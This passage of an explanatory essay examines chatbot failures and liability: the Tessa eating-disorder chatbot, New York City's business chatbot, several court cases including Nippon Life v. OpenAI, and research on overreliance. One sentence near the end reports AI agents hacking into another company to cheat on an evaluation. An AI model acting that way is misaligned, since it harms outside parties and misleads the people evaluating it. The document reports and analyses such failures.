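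Seven reviewers found these problems by reading the conversation transcripts at least once a month from December 2019 to May 2020. They covered 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, which took no more than 60 hours in total. After many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onward. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing such reviews even after a programme is finished, because any later change might introduce new faults.

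Whether Tessa was ever purely rule-based is disputed. It used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive, negative or unclear, and *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was therefore not purely rule-based. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped to choose among replies that people had written, so it could pick an unsuitable reply, as the examples show, but could not compose new advice.

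The team tested this version in a randomised trial, published as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list, and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly further in the chatbot group, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell further at three months (by 0.29 standard deviations), but the difference was no longer significant at six. Changes in depression, anxiety and acceptance of thinness as an ideal did not differ between the groups.

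The most important result was that the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with the chatbot at three months (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six (1.26 to 3.59). An odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common, so these figures do not mean that twice as many women stayed well. A comparison with a waiting list also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of receiving any programme. Still, the trial gave NEDA a reasonable basis for offering Tessa, and MDedge reported that NEDA agreed to put the chatbot on its website.

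### The upgrade and the withdrawal

In 2022 Cass gave Tessa what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade", with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could now compose replies that no eating-disorder specialist had written or read. The earlier trial provided no evidence about the safety of this feature. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what happened after the upgrade.

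In the spring of 2023 NEDA decided to close its telephone helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that six paid employees and about 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. In an email to volunteers on 31 March, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, described a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology and named Tessa as the resource. The staff had recently voted to unionise, and former workers called the closure retaliation. NEDA denied this and cited rising demand, waiting times and legal liability. Thompson later said people had conflated two separate decisions, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could provide the same human connection. Fitzsimmons-Craft had said publicly that Tessa was not an open-ended listener like the helpline.

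Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot after hearing about the closure. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for details, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, Maxwell said it did so even after she had told it about her eating disorder. Such advice may be ordinary for the general public, but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder.

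NEDA's head of communications, Sarah Chase, had earlier told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". She called Maxwell's post "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted her comments after seeing screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and received similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after Maxwell had sent it the screenshots.

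### Who knew, and whether anyone was hurt

NEDA and Cass disagree about the upgrade. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. Both could be right if the contract allowed for upgrades in general terms and nobody explained what this one did.

There had been warnings, including screenshots that NEDA passed on in October 2022. They came from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, and showed Tessa urging her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps. Cass said this text was pre-written, not produced by generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. The passage was quickly removed, but who wrote it remains unexplained. If Cass is right, the generative feature was not the only source of unsuitable advice, and reading the scripts would have been enough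 to find this example.

Rauws also said that in early 2023, before Maxwell's test, NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen at least one bad answer from the new feature, though it may not have known that a language model had written it.

None of these accounts identifies a user who became ill because of Tessa's advice. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot, and Ostroff apparently was too. Maxwell said she did not believe she would be alive if she had talked to Tessa during her illness, but she did not report that the chatbot had injured her. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* page lists the episode as diet advice to "users seeking help for eating disorders", but the published conversations come from testers.

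Some users may still have been harmed. Thompson told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had interacted with Tessa, and Maxwell pointed out that outsiders cannot tell how many of them received weight-loss advice. A person who relapsed after a conversation might never connect the two, or might not want to say so in public. The transcripts would at least show how many users received the advice, but Cass cited privacy when journalists asked about one earlier incident.

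Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the builders, is leading a randomised trial for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to a listing by Syfrah. The project will adapt the team's existing prevention chatbot, according to its description on TrialX.

### Correction after a complaint

Tessa's failure had three parts. The public used a different version from the one researchers had tested. The monthly transcript reviews that had caught the early errors either stopped or missed the new ones. Cass and NEDA then corrected answers only when someone complained. *Moffatt* was partly similar. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted its bereavement page, and the airline noted the problem after a customer sent it a screenshot. It is not known how Air Canada had tested or monitored the chatbot.

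A complaint does not always lead to a correction. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners with city rules. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY tested it and published the results in March 2024. According to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal. It also got the minimum wage wrong. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

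The city improved some answers, limited the questions that the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to treat its replies as legal advice. The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and marked it for closure to save money. It was offline by 4 February 2026. As with Tessa, the evidence consists of tests, and The Markup does not name a business that broke the law on the chatbot's advice. But unlike Air Canada and NEDA, New York could not say after March 2024 that it had been unaware of its chatbot's errors when people encountered them.

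A German case from 2026 deals more directly with invented answers. Aesthetify, a cosmetic-medicine company run by two doctors with a large social media following, had a chatbot on its website for bookings and questions. When asked, the chatbot described both doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold. The company's website had never called them specialists, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. But it had advertised that some doctors it employed, or had employed, were specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have attributed the employees' qualifications to the owners, but this is a guess.

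On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that the judges treated the chatbot as part of the business, not as a third party, and held the company responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data. This goes further than *Moffatt*, where liability depended on a lack of reasonable care. But the remedy was narrower. The association sued under unfair competition law and obtained an order against misleading advertising, so it did not have to show that a patient had relied on the claims, and nobody received damages. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

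DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two cases may show a trend toward strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for what a company's chatbot tells its customers. Two decisions under different laws, one from a small-claims tribunal and the other open to appeal, are weak evidence of a trend. DLA Piper had found no similar American ruling by June 2026, but California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable, or argue that someone else, including the person who relied on the answer, was partly at fault.

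## Faulty system or misplaced trust

Arguments over cases like *Mata* often confuse what caused the harm with who is responsible for it. Most harms have several causes. The fake *Varghese* decision reached Judge Castel because ChatGPT made it up and because LoDuca never looked for it. Responsibility depends on other facts, chiefly who had a duty to prevent the error and who was able to. One can therefore think both that a faulty answer caused the harm in *Mata* and that the lawyers deserved the penalty.

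Critics disagree about what causes these harms and who is responsible for them. Some say that the system failed, while others reply that nothing malfunctioned, because developers build language models to produce plausible text. On responsibility, some blame people for misplacing their trust in the system, and others object that the person closest to the error gets blamed even when designers and deployers shaped the outcome.

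### Whether anything malfunctioned

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about AI policy assume that deployed systems work, when many do not. They want regulators to ask first whether a system works, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and sorted them by how the technology failed. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others are badly engineered, fail in conditions their designers did not plan for, or do less than their vendors claim.

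The paper predates ChatGPT, but its categories fit the later cases fairly well. One kind of engineering failure is a missing safety feature. Raji and colleagues give the example of a Nest smoke alarm that people could silence with a wave of the hand. The company discovered that people could also silence it by accident, and the alarm had no failsafe. A chatbot that writes a case citation without looking it up lacks a similar safeguard.

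Official assessments use the same classification. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the taxonomy under "Risks from malfunctions", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists fabricated information among malfunctions. But the interim report traces these problems to "confusion or misinformation" about what a model can do, which leads people to rely on it too much, so its malfunction category includes mistakes by users.

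Raji and colleagues also count some user errors as system failures, because designers can prevent them with instructions, warnings or error messages. One example is the Las Vegas police's use of unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches. This view is reasonable as advice to designers but less convincing as a claim about causes, since it treats almost any foreseeable user mistake as a fault in the product.

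Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to describing a chatbot's false statements as malfunctions. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide the truth. A language model writes true and false sentences by the same process, so an invented case is ordinary output. They also consider the word "hallucination" misleading, because it suggests that the model usually perceives the facts and occasionally misperceives them.

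Whether ordinary output can also be a malfunction depends on the standard used to judge it. A base model works as intended when it continues a text plausibly, but a legal research tool that cites a real case for the opposite of its holding fails at what its vendor sells it to do, even if the model inside it is running normally.

The charge of indifference to truth is also a little overstated, because models have some information about which of their answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of this using AUROC, the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, the scores cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

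This signal is too weak to remove most errors without also losing many right answers. In the paper's example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining must discard more than half of its right answers. It would answer fewer than 40 out of 100 questions.

### Overreliance and careless automation

The case for blaming the user is strongest for lawyers, because they have a professional duty to check AI output. Some now leave themselves no time to do so. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that a judge caught an attorney using a chatbot to answer questions from the bench during a hearing, and barred lawyers from relying on AI for real-time answers in her court.

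An older distinction from research on automation helps separate such lawyers from other users. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on a machine "misuse", neglect of a useful one "disuse", and automating a task without due regard for the effects on people "abuse", a term they applied to designers and managers. Schwartz misused ChatGPT in their sense. Tessa is closer to abuse, because Cass added a generative feature to a service for people at risk of eating disorders, and a user who read the reply had done nothing careless. Parasuraman and Riley had operators such as pilots in mind, so applying their terms to the public stretches them somewhat.

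Experiments suggest that ordinary users trust language models too much, partly because of how the answers are written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better.

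In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's confidence, the gap between people's confidence and the model's narrowed for all three models, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence was very strong in two of the three sub-experiments (a Bayes factor above 100, meaning that the data were over 100 times as likely if the improvement was real as if it was not) and moderate in the third (6.48).

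*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice, with 288 participants in total. When people did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's text than on a lawyer's. Yet in the last experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance. Participants only stated their willingness and had nothing at stake, so the results may overstate how readily people would act on such advice in a real dispute.

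Warnings can help if they come with the answer. In a preregistered experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, found that first-person expressions of doubt made participants agree less often with the system and answer more accurately, though some overreliance on wrong answers remained. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is less useful because it doesn't indicate which answers to check. Expressions of doubt are also limited, as the AUROC figures indicate, because a model will express doubt about some right answers and none about some wrong ones.

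People may also never see a warning. After Amazon's facial-recognition product falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, the company defended it by saying that police should set a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues note that Amazon's own marketing used 80% or 85% and that the advice to raise the threshold was buried in manuals.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A pending lawsuit in Chicago tests how far a developer can shift responsibility to its users. Kalish (2026) sets out the insurer's account in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her attorney told her that the release she had signed ruled out reopening the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT answered that she had. She then dismissed her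 attorneys and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case.

According to the complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. After the court denied her motion, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit. Kalish reports more than 60 filings across the two suits and one fabricated citation. Nippon Life says responding cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to O'Neal in *New Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT Practices Law Without a License*.

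Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately induced Dela Torre to break the settlement (tortious interference with a contract), practised law without a licence, and aided her abuse of the legal process.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

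OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require, because it generates text by predicting words. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe the technology in much the same way, but to warn people against trusting it.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by saying that ChatGPT knows nothing while praising it as a tool that improves access to justice. The two statements are compatible, since a tool can be useful without knowing anything. Nippon replies more convincingly that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that people at OpenAI decided how to train the model. Nippon also alleges that the company knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

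Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that OpenAI's system is faulty by design because nothing makes it refuse when giving legal information turns into practicing law, and that neither accuracy nor disclaimers would fix this. Product liability, the basis of this argument, is not among the complaint's three claims, but Nippon has since invoked it in its reply to OpenAI. Nippon also chose an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals over the 1917 act that bans corporations from providing legal services, although Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious fit. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

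### What a disclaimer is worth in court

Courts in Georgia and Munich have responded very differently to the argument that users should have checked the AI's output. In both cases, the person suing was someone the AI had described falsely, not someone who had relied on it.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

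*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the order, in which the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he had established that the output was false. AEI reports that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link to the complaint.

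Walters also failed to show fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and the judge refused to treat releasing a model known to make errors as negligent in itself, since that would amount to strict liability. Walters had also admitted that he suffered no actual damage. Goldman thinks little can be learned about stronger claims from one this weak. The ruling on disclaimers in particular relied on the statement's only recipient being unusually well informed.

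The Munich case, decided on 28 May 2026, concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search began by confirming the suspicion. It linked two publishers to dubious businesses they had no connection to. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the first source cited in the overview was a law firm's warning, which was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

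Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the possibility of disproving a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it. German press law already applies this rule to front-page headlines that readers can understand without the article inside. The overview gave a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

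Checking the links might not have settled the matter. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that AI Overviews answered correctly 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. A user who relied on the sources would therefore have doubted many correct answers along with the false ones.

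The two rulings differ partly because Walters had to prove at least negligence, while the German publishers sought an order to stop the statements, which does not require proof of fault. The Munich judges also left open a narrower rule, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced similar text.

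Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the ruling as part of a convergence among German courts, citing the Hamm decision and others from Frankfurt and Hamburg. But the ruling is a temporary injunction from a regional court, and Google has said it will appeal, calling the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

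### The nearest human

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation at short notice.

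*Mata* fits this pattern poorly, because Schwartz and LoDuca had enough time and warning to withdraw the brief. The pattern better fits a self-represented litigant who has no legal database and no training in reading cases. It also describes what Air Canada attempted when it argued that Moffatt should have found the right policy on another page.

Even in *Mata*, though, Elish's argument shows a limit of the proceedings. In a sanctions hearing, the court examines the conduct of the people who filed a document. Punishing the lawyers was justified, but OpenAI was not a party, so the design of ChatGPT went unexamined and nobody had to explain why it would produce excerpts from a decision that did not exist.

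### Three tests

The table applies three tests to the main cases. The first asks about the cause, and the other two bear on responsibility.

| Case | Would a correct output have prevented the harm? | Would a reasonable check have caught the error? | Did the person relying on it have reason to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Mostly. Without the fake cases there was nothing to expose, though the lawyers' later lies were their own. | Yes. Avianca's lawyers reported the problem within two weeks. | Yes. They had a professional duty, and one search had already failed. |
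| *Moffatt* | Probably. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. | Yes, by reading the linked page. There is no evidence that the phone call revealed the rule. | No, according to the tribunal. |
| Tessa | Yes, for any user whom the advice harmed, but nobody has identified one. | By a user in distress, perhaps not. By NEDA or Cass, yes, through transcript reviews. | Users had little. NEDA and Cass had some after the warning of October 2022. |

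Faulty output was a cause in all three cases, but the person who relied on it was clearly at fault only in *Mata*. The second column is less decisive than it looks. Moffatt could have caught the error by opening one link, but not opening it was not necessarily careless. A transcript review finds a generative chatbot's bad answer only after somebody has received it, so it protects only later users.

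### Harm from systems that work

Some critics of AI policy conclude from such incidents that present harms come mainly from systems that fail. The incidents cannot establish this, because people noticed and collected them for their false or unsuitable answers. Charlotin's database and the 283 cases of Raji and colleagues have the same limitation. Raji and colleagues kept an incident only if a failure of the technology had caused the harm. Their 283 cases out of 800 are not a meaningful share either, because they also excluded incidents where nobody had claimed that the technology was AI or data-driven. Estimating the share of harms that come from failure would require a sample of AI harms collected regardless of whether the system worked.

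Raji and colleagues' more modest claim, that regulators should first ask whether a product works, survives this objection. Another part of their argument looks weaker now than it did in 2022, when they called fears of losing control of highly capable AI "extremely premature". Kalish recounts that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company to cheat on an evaluation, and that OpenAI described them as "going to extreme lengths". The agents were not acting as intended, but the harm came from their competence.

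*Nippon Life* shows how a system can do harm while giving its user what she asks for. If the insurer's account is right, most of its costs came from dozens of documents that ChatGPT drafted well enough for Dela Torre to file, and little came from the one fabricated citation. ChatGPT's agreement that her lawyers had gaslit her may have been bad advice, but searching a legal database would not have shown that.

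Two studies cited by Kalish found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Some of these litigants have good claims but can't afford a lawyer, while others have claims that a lawyer would have told them to drop and that their opponents must still answer. A model that never invented a citation would help both groups, but it would also make unchecked filings harder to recognise, because invented citations are one of the easiest signs to spot.
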